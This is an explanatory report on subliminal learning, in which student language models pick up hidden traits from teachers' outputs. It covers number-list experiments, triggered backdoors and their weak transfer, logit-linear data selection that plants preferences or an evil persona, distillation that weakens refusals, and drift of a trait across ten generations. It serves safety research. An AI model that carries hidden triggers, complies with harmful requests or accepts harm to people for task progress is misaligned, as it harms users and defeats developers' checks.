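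A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this works. Suppose its liking for owls is 2w₁ + w₂, and the numbers it writes depend only on w₁ − w₂. The teacher's weights change by (0.2, 0.1), which raises its liking for owls by 0.5 and w₁ − w₂ by 0.1. Imitating the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by (0.05, −0.05), because that is the smallest weight change that raises w₁ − w₂ by 0.1. The student's liking for owls rises by 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's increase, even though owls never appear in the data.

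If a student from another base model writes numbers in the same way, but its liking for owls is w₁ + 3w₂, the same training lowers that liking by 0.1. Without a shared starting point, imitating the teacher's numbers can strengthen or weaken the trait.

The theorem covers one small step, but real distillation takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps keep moving the student towards the trait. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a larger change in the teacher at first makes the teacher easier to tell apart from the original model, but it can reduce the fraction of the change that a student recovers over many steps.

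Nor does the theorem apply directly to a teacher that has its trait only from a system prompt, since the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues give a different argument for this case. For a request p and an answer r, they define the preference gap as

G = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − log P(r | neutral prompt, p),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and the second term is an average over several neutral prompts. The teacher writes its answers under the trait prompt, so it tends to pick answers that this prompt makes more probable. The average of G over its answers is therefore positive whenever the prompt affects them at all. (It equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers, which is never negative.)

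Each answer may contain very little of this signal. Suppose the owl prompt raises the chance that a number begins with 7 from 10 to 12 per cent. The average gap in log-probability is about 0.002 per number. Over 10,000 lists of ten numbers each, this adds up to about 210, so the dataset is e²¹⁰ times as probable under the owl prompt as under a neutral one. This helps explain why experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes.

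Measurements by Liu and colleagues fit this picture. The preference gap of a single example correlated only weakly, between 0.05 and 0.27, with how far one training step on it moved the student towards the trait. When they sorted examples into ten groups by preference gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and how far its student moved was between 0.77 and 0.85.

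### Teachers and students with different base models

A teacher and student often come from different model families. DeepSeek's six distilled models, for example, started from Qwen and Llama weights, not DeepSeek's own. It therefore matters for the network whether number lists and similar data can pass traits between families.

Traits seem to pass only weakly between different base models. Liu and colleagues tested transfer among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and found it substantially weaker between models than within one, even when they picked the examples with the largest preference gaps as measured by the student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found weak transfer between base models.

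*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations (its internal signals) to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's outputs learns a similar one. The vector has recognizable effects, such as more talk of cats, and idiosyncratic effects on unrelated outputs such as numbers. Filtering the data removes the recognizable effects. The idiosyncratic effects that remain can teach the vector to a model with the same internal structure, but they differ from one model to another.

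They tested this by checking whether a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict text from another model with the same trait. Ai2's OLMo-3-7B-Instruct became worse at predicting Qwen's number lists when it used its own vectors. But the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 each predicted the other's text better with their own vectors. Later versions of a model may therefore still pick up hidden signals from others in the same family.

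Ordinary language can carry traits between families more easily. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. Their method, logit-linear selection, uses a model to score how much a system prompt s would strengthen the preference for r⁺:

score = [log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

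Researchers keep the examples with the highest scores and train a student on them without the system prompt. Students have picked up animal preferences, the persona of an evil ruler, and a habit of answering in a language that did not appear in the data. The selected examples had these effects on models with different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effects as transferring to different student models, unlike those of the classic number experiment.

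The method works by accumulating weak correlations. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of 10,000 random examples add up to around 100 above or below zero, while those of 10,000 examples from the top tenth add up to about 17,500. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, say that transfer between architectures happens because language models represent prompt-answer pairs in similar ways, so examples that push one model towards a behaviour tend to push others the same way.

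In these experiments, the scoring model wrote none of the training text. A filtering link, like the one from Llama to SmolLM3, can therefore pass on a trait in principle, even between model families. However, Aden-Ali and colleagues chose examples for their effect on the trait. A developer who filters web pages for educational value isn't selecting for that effect, so ordinary filtering probably has a much smaller effect.

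Some transfer between families that seems hidden may also have a visible cause. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues review, a teacher with a secret preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. A language model that had been told about the preference removed every answer in which it detected even a subtle sign of it. Students from other families still acquired the preference. Researchers later found that the remaining answers contained slight traces of it, which people and language models could often identify by reading the data.

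### Is it an artifact of low-rank training?

Researchers trained most of these students with LoRA, which adds a small update to each weight matrix. The update's rank limits how many independent directions the matrix can change in. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on this limit. If they are right, developers could avoid subliminal learning by training all the weights.

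Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B students on 10,000 number lists at ranks from 1 to 512. In one series, Qwen students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512, against a baseline of about 9 per cent. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer.

The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. Students trained under a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 98 per cent of answers when tested under the same prompt. Under Qwen's default prompt, the figure was about 1 per cent. A developer who tests a student under only one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

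To find out what the student learns, Blank and colleagues removed the steering vector from the teacher's activations but left its system prompt in place. The resulting data passed on almost nothing. The trait did pass when they used the vector instead of the prompt. Undoing the student's change along the learned vector removed more than half of the effect. A trait passed only if its vector could induce it in the original model. For example, steering could not make Qwen favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn those preferences either.

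The two accounts are compatible up to a point. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning, in Qwen, Llama or OLMo models, and suggest that the student learns the vector too weakly for its behaviour to change. But learning a vector does not in itself require low-rank training, and two other studies found transfer without it:

| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | Training examples | Result of full fine-tuning |
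|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | 10,000 | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | 10,000 | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Trained steering vector | 10,000 | Transfer |
| Feng and colleagues | System prompt | 25,800, then many more | Almost none at first, transfer with more data |

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, trained a steering vector to make the teacher express a chosen preference or phrase as strongly as possible. They then used the highest strength at which the teacher could still write number lists. All four of their models showed meaningful transfer with steering, compared with only one with system prompts, and full fine-tuning did not prevent transfer. The steered teachers had much stronger traits than a prompt would give them, so the result shows that transfer under full fine-tuning is possible, but not that it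 is common.

Feng and colleagues dispute the shape of Nief's curve. Small additions need a higher learning rate (larger training steps) than big ones. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, students named cats 87 per cent of the time at rank 1 and 3 per cent after full fine-tuning. These figures show how much transfer can occur, because the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the strongest trait at each rank. A developer who tunes for performance on the intended task may see less.

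They argue that the cause is regularization in general, meaning any constraint that keeps training from fitting the data too freely. A rank-256 student barely learned the trait from 10,000 examples, but with a penalty on large changes, it learned the trait at least as well as an ordinary rank-8 student. Adding unique examples also strengthened transfer, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect. A likely explanation is that regularization favours simple solutions, and a single general change, such as liking cats, is a simpler way to imitate the teacher than many separate adjustments for different numbers.

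Subliminal learning can also happen without LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more examples than rank-2 training, so it offers limited protection when a student learns from a lot of data. DeepSeek's distilled models each trained on about 800,000 examples, far more than the students in these experiments. However, their base models differed from their teacher's, which would have weakened any hidden signal.

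### How much of a trait passes

To compare links, it helps to measure what fraction of a teacher's trait level one student takes on. This fraction is the transfer share. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, estimated it for a tendency to comply with harmful requests. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B teachers to refuse less, had them answer harmless prompts, and trained students from the same base models on the answers. They then tested teachers and students on 100 harmful requests and calculated

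transfer share = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (steered teacher's rate − unsteered teacher's rate),

where the rate is the percentage of requests that led to unsafe answers.

| Steering strength | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Transfer share | Llama teacher | Llama student | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
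| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The transfer share was higher when the teacher was more compromised. Qwen students took on a substantial part of the trait even from a moderately compromised teacher. Llama students stayed close to the control until the teacher complied with almost everything, perhaps because their original safety training was harder to shift.

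Reducing the steering strength from 0.25 to 0.15 cut the Qwen teacher's excess of unsafe answers by 38 per cent and its student's by 65 per cent. For Llama, the cuts were 54 per cent for the teacher and 90 per cent for the student. If alignment training works in a similar way, partly aligning a badly compromised teacher could help its students more than it helps the teacher's own users. The evidence is thin, however. König and colleagues trained only one student at each strength, and with 100 test requests, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance. The training data was also ordinary prose, so part of the transfer may have come from a visibly more compliant tone.

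The transfer share also depends on the training method. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* compares three ways of learning from a misaligned teacher. The least misalignment passed when students trained on the teacher's text. More passed when students matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or when the teacher scored text the students wrote.

The choice of data changed how much misalignment passed to the student, and the teacher determined where it appeared. Misalignment spread more readily to the same kind of task than to the same subject, so a student whose teacher gave bad medical advice would be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad summaries of medical texts. The variety of the data may also matter. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that random numbers and gibberish passed on a preference more effectively than medical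 text in experiments that used a different way of matching the teacher.

### Traits that appear only on a trigger

A backdoor is a harmful trait designed to stay hidden. A model with one behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or number. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a teacher passes on backdoors to a student with how well it passes on a broader property, knowledge of a benchmark's questions.

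The benchmark knowledge passed even through lists of numbers. A small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights scored 50.0 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After training on number lists from a larger Qwen3 model that had studied ARC's training questions, it scored 56.3 per cent. With lists from a larger model that had not studied them, it scored 47.4 per cent. The two models differ in size, so they cannot have started from the same weights, though both belong to the Qwen3 family. A similar test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was less convincing, because the student of the prepared teacher scored only 1.5 points more than the student of the ordinary one, a difference of about three questions. Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once.

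The backdoors did not pass to students through text. Teachers refused at least 98.5 per cent of requests that contained the trigger. Students trained on text from those teachers refused 1.7 per cent on average, slightly less than the 2.2 per cent for the original models. But students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token refused about 20 per cent on average, and one Gemma student reached 85.5 per cent without seeing any examples of the backdoor.

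This makes sense if the trigger never appears while the teacher writes the training data. The teacher's text then shows only normal behaviour, while its full probabilities contain small differences that rarely affect which word it writes. The small number of examples may also have contributed. The backdoor students had all their weights trained on only 3,000 examples, and Feng and colleagues found that even a simple preference doesn't pass to the student under full fine-tuning on much larger sets of number lists.

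A tendency to deceive only in rare situations may therefore be less likely than a general one to pass from teacher to student, at least when the student learns from sampled text. The risk is higher for companies that distil their own models, because they can use the teacher's full output probabilities. Outsiders who collect answers from a closed model usually see only text.

### What filters remove

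Filters can remove text that displays a trait, such as harmful advice, praise of owls or an answer containing a known trigger. They can also check facts, formatting and whether code runs. But they do little to remove a signal made up of slightly unusual choices among acceptable answers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from control lists, and it scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

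Earlier work that Nief and colleagues describe traced the signal that carries a trait to divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Excluding those tokens from training stopped the trait from passing to the student. But finding them requires knowing which traits to compare, and a developer who already knows that a teacher has a harmful trait could choose another teacher.

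Methods that do not assume a known trait have worked less well. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tests ways of estimating how much each token influences the trained model. Most identified the most influential tokens, but students trained on the tokens ranked least influential sometimes learned the trait as well as students trained on randomly selected tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports no evidence of the hidden preference in a model's activations while it reads the data.

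Rewriting the text does not always prevent transfer either. Liu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between copies of one model even after rewriting. Using a teacher from a different model family from the student's is more reliable, because it greatly weakens hidden signals in data such as number lists, but it does not stop traits that show in the meaning or style of ordinary text.

### Limiting drift during training

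Developers can also act on the student's training instead of its data. Liu and colleagues propose a method that watches for movement towards a particular trait. Before training, they compare how a model rates a fixed set of answers under a trait prompt and under neutral prompts, and use the differences to calculate a weight for each answer. During training, they compute

d = w · (ℓ − ℓ₀),

where w is the list of weights, ℓ holds the student's current log-probabilities for the answers, and ℓ₀ holds those of the original model. They allow d to vary within a narrow range, and add a penalty proportional to the square of any excess on either side.

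This reduced the rate of misaligned answers in the malicious-teacher experiment from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. It also consistently reduced the transfer of animal preferences in Qwen. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that a general penalty for moving away from the original weights strengthened transfer. A developer who restricts all changes to the weights as a precaution could therefore make the problem worse.

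The main limitation is that developers have to name the trait in advance. A student could also acquire it in a way that the fixed answers do not measure. Liu and colleagues mention a related method that suppressed misalignment in short training runs, but the behaviour later returned, apparently through other pathways in the model.

### Why the number of students can mislead

Links between models differ greatly in strength, unlike contacts in the simplest epidemic models, and a student can take on any fraction of a trait. Subliminal learning resembles a pathogen that spreads easily within one species and rarely jumps to another. An epidemiologist studying such a disease would give less weight to contacts between species than to contacts within one.

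The sum of a teacher's transfer shares over all its students is therefore a better measure of its direct influence than the number of students. Suppose teacher A has 40 students from other families with a transfer share of 0.01 each, while teacher B has three students from its own family with a share of 0.4 each. A's shares add up to 0.4 and B's to 1.2, so if resources allow for aligning only one of them, aligning B does three times as much for the students.

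The order can reverse if a developer wants to remove a different trait. If that trait is visible in ordinary text, A's students might each have a share of 0.2, for a total of 8, far more than B's three students could reach even if they took on the trait completely.

The family trees on Hugging Face leave out distillation, but they show which teachers and students descend from the same weights. Those pairs should count for more when the concern is a hidden trait. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has the same base model as the checkpoint that wrote much of its training data, while the six Qwen and Llama models do not. R1 was therefore the student most likely to pick up hidden traits from that checkpoint, although all seven are equal in a simple count.

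## Whether safe behaviour survives distillation

One reason to align a widely used teacher is the hope that its future students will become safer too. But most of the evidence on transfer concerns unwanted traits, including hidden ones, and refusal of harmful requests may not transfer in the same way. Distillation could give a student the teacher's safe behaviour, leave the student's existing safety unchanged, or make it less safe.

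### Answers without refusals

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found the third outcome. Their teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical language model they describe as safety-aligned. They sent it 48,000 harmless questions from public medical datasets, saw only its answers, and used 25,000 of those answers to train Meta's Llama 3 8B with LoRA. This took 16 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $12.

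They then gave all three models 50 harmful medical requests, such as how to forge a prescription, and a set of 5,000 that another model had generated. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers, 50 requests | Answered instead of refusing, 50 requests | Unsafe answers, 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 14% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B, untouched | 46% | 78% | 48% |
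| Llama 3 8B after distillation (student) | 86% | 94% | 65% |

After distillation, the student was less safe than both its teacher and the student before distillation. The classifier's verdict changed between the two versions of the student on 22 of the 50 requests. The distilled version gave 20 more unsafe answers, so 21 verdicts must have changed from safe to unsafe and one from unsafe to safe.

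The teacher's figures, however, are hard to reconcile. If Meditron gave a real answer to only 14 per cent of the requests, Llama Guard must have marked many refusals or warnings as unsafe to reach 66 per cent. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the student's answers to harmless questions were less like the teacher's (0.42) than the untouched model's were (0.50), which casts doubt on Jahan and Sun's claim that the student picked up Meditron's medical skill while losing safety. The study also had no comparison student trained on harmless answers from another source, so it can't show that Meditron in particular caused the loss of safety.

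There is a simple reason why refusals might not pass from teacher to student. Ordinary distillation on text minimizes

−Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer yᵢ to question xᵢ. If every xᵢ is harmless, two teachers that differ only in how they handle harmful requests can produce the same dataset.

Suppose a teacher refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and mistakenly refuses one harmless question in a thousand. Its answers to 25,000 harmless questions would include about 25 refusals, and a filter for correct answers would remove them. The student would then be trained only on direct answers, which could weaken its own tendency to refuse.

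In this respect, refusing harmful requests resembles a backdoor. The backdoors that Mansurov and colleagues tested barely transferred to students through text. They transferred much better when the trigger was made of words common in the training data, such as "name" and "many", and the student matched the teacher's full probabilities on everyday prompts. Under these conditions, four students refused 57.5 per cent of triggered requests on average. A student may therefore need data close to the situations in which the teacher refuses, even when it has access to the teacher's probabilities.

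### Losing refusals and keeping them

Safety can also decline when both teacher and student are aligned. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled a larger model into a smaller one within each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers, and the students learned equally from those answers and from the teacher's probabilities.

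The experiment compared two prompt templates, or ways of formatting the training text. One was a chat template, which adds special markers where the user's and the assistant's turns begin, and the other was plain text. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student complied with on two standard tests. Both tests used the chat template, as most deployed models do.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
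|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 27% | 27% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 18% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36% | 35% | 41% |

Training with the chat template damaged safety more than training on plain text did in every row. It also taught the students more. Llama's score for following instructions rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with the template, but only to 24.8 with plain text. A developer who chooses plain text for safety therefore gives up some usefulness.

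Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model learns to refuse largely through the chat format, so harmless training in that format overwrites what it learned. Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. In an aligned model, harmful and harmless prompts produce activations that differ along a "refusal direction". This direction barely changed after plain-text training (its cosine similarity to the original was 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is identical), but after chat training the similarity was only 0.53 to 0.75.

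But training on plain text may partly shift the damage to conditions the main tests do not cover. When the researchers tested the models without the chat template, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose after plain-text training from 20 to 41 per cent for Gemma and from 45 to 58 per cent for Qwen.

Much of the loss also seems to have little to do with the teacher. Fine-tuning Gemma on the reference answers, with the chat template but no teacher, raised its compliance on SORRY-Bench to 53 per cent, about the same as distillation did. Qwen showed the same pattern on HarmBench. Llama's compliance on HarmBench rose to only 23 per cent without a teacher, against 40 per cent with one, so distillation probably added to the damage there.

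All these students were trained with rank-8 LoRA. Budathoki and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to have a similar effect but did not test it. The size of the effect could differ considerably between the two methods, as it does for subliminal learning.

Students can also keep the safety they had before distillation. In the experiment by König and colleagues, the control students learned from at most 1,000 harmless answers written by an unmodified copy of the same model, and stayed about as safe as that copy. Their refusals may have survived because a model has little to learn from answers it might have written itself.

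Different students of one teacher can move in opposite directions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answer science and general reasoning questions, then trained three students from other base models on its correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

| Student | Compliance on HarmBench, before and after | Compliance on SORRY-Bench, before and after |
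|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 21% | 34% → 49% |
| Ministral-8B | 39% → 32% | 68% → 58% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 11% → 9% | 33% → 25% |

Qwen2.5 refused less often after distillation, while the other two students refused more often on SORRY-Bench. Their changes on HarmBench were too small to rule out chance. Qwen2.5 and Granite started from similar levels, so room to improve alone doesn't explain the difference. Training on harmless data can apparently pass on some of a teacher's caution, but nobody yet knows how to predict which students will pick it up.

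### Passing on safety deliberately

If refusals disappear because the data contains none, an obvious remedy is to include harmful requests and the teacher's safe responses to them. Deliberative alignment does this and also includes the teacher's reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied it with seven teachers and six students:

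1. Give a reasoning model a harmful or harmless prompt together with the relevant safety policy.
2. Have it reason about the policy and then respond.
3. Discard unsafe responses, using Llama Guard as the judge.
4. Fine-tune the student on the prompts, reasoning and responses, but leave out the policies, so that it has to learn to apply them from memory.

Larger teachers gave safer responses on the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Some strong teachers were poor at aligning particular students, even when teacher and student shared a base model. Weak teachers could also reduce a student's general usefulness, measured by tests of mathematics and knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B lost 48 to 57 per cent of its usefulness when it learned from the reasoning of a model with only 1.5 billion weights.

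Students also kept some unsafe behaviour from their base models. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight responses to each harmful prompt and found many prompts for which a student's first response was unsafe but most of the eight were safe. In the unsafe responses, the student's internal state tended to still be close to its base model's.

They used this to choose whichever of the eight responses looked least like the base model's. Successful attacks fell by 28 to 35 per cent on average across three tests. However, the student has to generate eight responses each time, and its scores fell by about 8 per cent in mathematics and 11 per cent in general knowledge.

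*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower form of distillation. The teacher is a copy of the student with the student's own refusal direction added to its activations. This teacher refuses every request, including harmless ones, so a student that fully imitated it would be useless.

The method therefore limits what the student can learn. It first finds the 50 tokens whose probabilities the steering raises most consistently. The student then writes its own responses to 100 harmful requests, and training moves its probabilities closer to the teacher's for only those 50 tokens.

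| Model | Successful attacks, before and after | General capability score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The models lost little usefulness overall, though all four scored one or two points lower on a test of following instructions. The benefit was also small for the Llama models. Besides the 100 requests, Li and colleagues used another 320 instructions to find the refusal direction. More importantly for a distillation network, each model learned from a modified copy of itself. The result therefore shows that distillation can strengthen refusals with little data and little loss of usefulness, but not that refusals pass from a popular teacher to students with other base models.

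Adding safety data can also make a student less safe. Tang and Yen fine-tuned some of their students on safety examples after distillation, and compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests rose to about 60 per cent. Preference training, which contrasts a better answer with a worse one, worked much better on the same prompts. It cut compliance from 21 to 7 per cent for the Qwen2.5 student of the unmodified teacher. Developers therefore need to test the finished student, even if its training data includes safe behaviour.

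### Good and bad traits through the same link

If bad traits passed more easily than good ones, that would matter a great deal for choosing which models to align first. Tang and Yen measured how both passed through the same links. They trained two copies of each teacher on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harming people when that served its task and the other to avoid the risk. Each copy then answered the same harmless questions, and students learned from the correct answers.

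The ManagerBench test measured how often each model gave up some progress on a task to avoid harming people. The unmodified Qwen3-32B did so in 51 per cent of scenarios, its harm-avoiding copy in 56 per cent and its harm-accepting copy in 25 per cent. The corresponding figures for the Qwen2.5 students were 46, 59 and 31 per cent.

These scores give a transfer share for each direction, measured against the unmodified teacher and its students:

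| Teacher | Student | Share, towards avoiding harm | Share, towards accepting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | −0.27 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Ministral-8B | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Granite-4.1-8B | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The good trait passed more strongly in five of the six pairs, sometimes changing the student's score more than it had changed the teacher's. But the shares of the teacher's change that students picked up from the harm-avoiding Qwen3 copy are unreliable, because that copy differed from the original by less than 6 points. Retraining a student with different random choices sometimes changed its score by 4 to 9 points, enough to shift such a share by 0.7 or more.

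The pattern was also less clear when students wrote the text and the teacher only scored it. The harm-accepting Qwen3 copy lowered harm avoidance by 6 and 7 points in two students, while the harm-avoiding copy raised it by 3 points in one and hardly at all in the other.

The good trait also had a drawback, because students of the harm-avoiding Qwen3 copy became more likely to hold back even when only property was at risk. Qwen2.5 chose the practical option in 85 per cent of such cases, down from 94 per cent before distillation.

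*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* also tested both directions, and aligned teachers again had the stronger effect. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers removed visibly misaligned text from a misaligned teacher's answers before training students on them, and kept everything the aligned teachers wrote. The students' earlier safety training may also have contributed to the difference.

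Evidence from outside safety research suggests the opposite. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis trained more than 4,000 small image, audio and language models for *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025). Where distillation clearly made students more like their teachers, it increased agreement with the teachers' mistakes more than agreement with their correct answers.

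Part of this may be a ceiling effect. If a model trained without the teacher already agrees with 95 per cent of the teacher's correct answers but only 40 per cent of its mistakes, distillation can raise the first figure by at most 5 points and the second by up to 60. Mislabelling an image is also not much like being disposed to cause harm.

Whether refusals survive distillation remains an open question. The teachers in Tang and Yen's experiment differed in how they weighed harm against success, but hardly at all in how often they refused harmful requests. König and colleagues weakened their teachers' refusals and did not test strengthened ones. A weakened habit of refusing plausibly passes through harmless data more easily than a strengthened one, because such data is full of direct answers anyway. However, no study here has measured both through the same link.

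### What aligning a teacher can change

Choosing targets requires comparing a student with how it would have turned out under a different teacher, because comparing it with its state before training can be misleading. For example, Granite avoided harm in 24 per cent of scenarios before distillation and in 28 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen3 copy, so it seemed to have become slightly safer. But it reached 45 per cent with the unmodified teacher, so correcting the harm-accepting one would have raised its score by about 17 percentage points.

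The benefit can be even larger when a teacher has lost most of its refusals, like the most heavily steered Qwen teacher of König and colleagues. Aligning such a teacher would remove a serious source of harm, but it would not give a student refusals it lacked to begin with, or prevent the losses that come from training on harmless data, regardless of its source.

Developers who align their students after distillation still benefit from a safer teacher. Preference training only narrowed the gap between students of the harm-accepting and unmodified Qwen3 teachers, from 15 to 13 points for Qwen2.5 students and from 17 to 7 points for Granite students.

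A model that rewrites a safe teacher's answers can undo their benefit to the student. Training on answers from the harm-avoiding Qwen3 copy raised Qwen2.5's harm avoidance from 35 to 59 per cent. When Ministral-8B, the least harm-avoiding of the three students before training, paraphrased those answers first, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance fell to about 25 per cent. A model that only rewords another's text should therefore be marked as a teacher on the network map, and it may need aligning first.

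The owner of an aligned teacher usually cannot control which questions other developers ask it. Even a model with enough students to be a superspreader will pass on few refusals if those students learn only from its solutions to maths problems. Its owner could publish a set of harmful requests with the model's safe responses for developers to mix into their data. This may do more to pass on refusals than making an already cautious teacher slightly more cautious.

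## What happens over many generations and among many models

A student can later teach other models, and many students learn from several teachers at once. The benefit of aligning a teacher therefore depends on whether its traits fade along a chain of students, and on how training on text from other sources affects them.

### An owl preference over ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a hidden trait through several lineages, chains of models in which each learns from the outputs of the one before. They extended the number-sequence experiment from one student to ten generations. The first teacher, generation 0, was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 90 short answers naming the owl. It continued 30,000 number sequences, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the continuations that passed a numbers-only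 filter. This student, generation 1, taught generation 2 in the same way, and so on.

Only the first teacher trained on text about owls. Every later model started from the original weights, so it could acquire the trait only through numbers.

Vo and colleagues ran three such lineages and asked every model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each. All of the teachers' answers mentioned owls. The share fell to 55.6 per cent in generation 1 and 21.1 per cent in generation 10. None of the original model's 300 answers mentioned owls.

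Most of the loss came at the first step, which kept 55.6 per cent of the previous level, while each later step kept about 90 per cent on average. If every step had kept only 55.6 per cent, owls would have appeared in about 0.3 per cent of answers by generation 10. The first step was also the only one where the type of training data changed, from owl text to numbers, which may explain the difference. A transfer share measured on a specially prepared teacher and its first student could therefore greatly underestimate how far a trait later spreads.

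The researchers also looked for the trait inside the models. For each question, they measured how far a model's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers. They took that direction from the teachers of the other two lineages to keep the test independent. By this measure, generation 10 still had about 0.58 of its teacher's value, and each generation lost less than the one before. If the same curve continued, generation 100 would have about 0.45, although ten generations are limited evidence for such a forecast.

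Whether the models showed the trait depended heavily on the system prompt:

| System prompt during the test | Teachers' answers that mention owls | Generation 10's answers that mention owls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 100% | 21% |
| A prompt introducing the model as ChatGPT | 97% | 2% |
| None | 80% | 0% |

The internal measure stayed positive on every question under all three conditions. A positive value alone is weak evidence, because a direction unrelated to owls also gave one. Vo and colleagues therefore added the difference between a generation-10 student and the original model to the original model's activations. Without a system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of answers, although the students never did under that condition. The same procedure had no effect with a student from a lineage that never had the trait.

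Nobody has yet tested whether a student model that shows no sign of a trait can still pass it on to its own students. If it can, testing behaviour alone will miss some of the teachers that need aligning.

### How filtering can end a lineage

A trait can fail to pass from a teacher to even its first students. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned eight teachers that differed only in random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. The teacher with the lowest share mostly wrote words instead of numbers, which left only 444 usable examples, and its students did not acquire the preference for owls.

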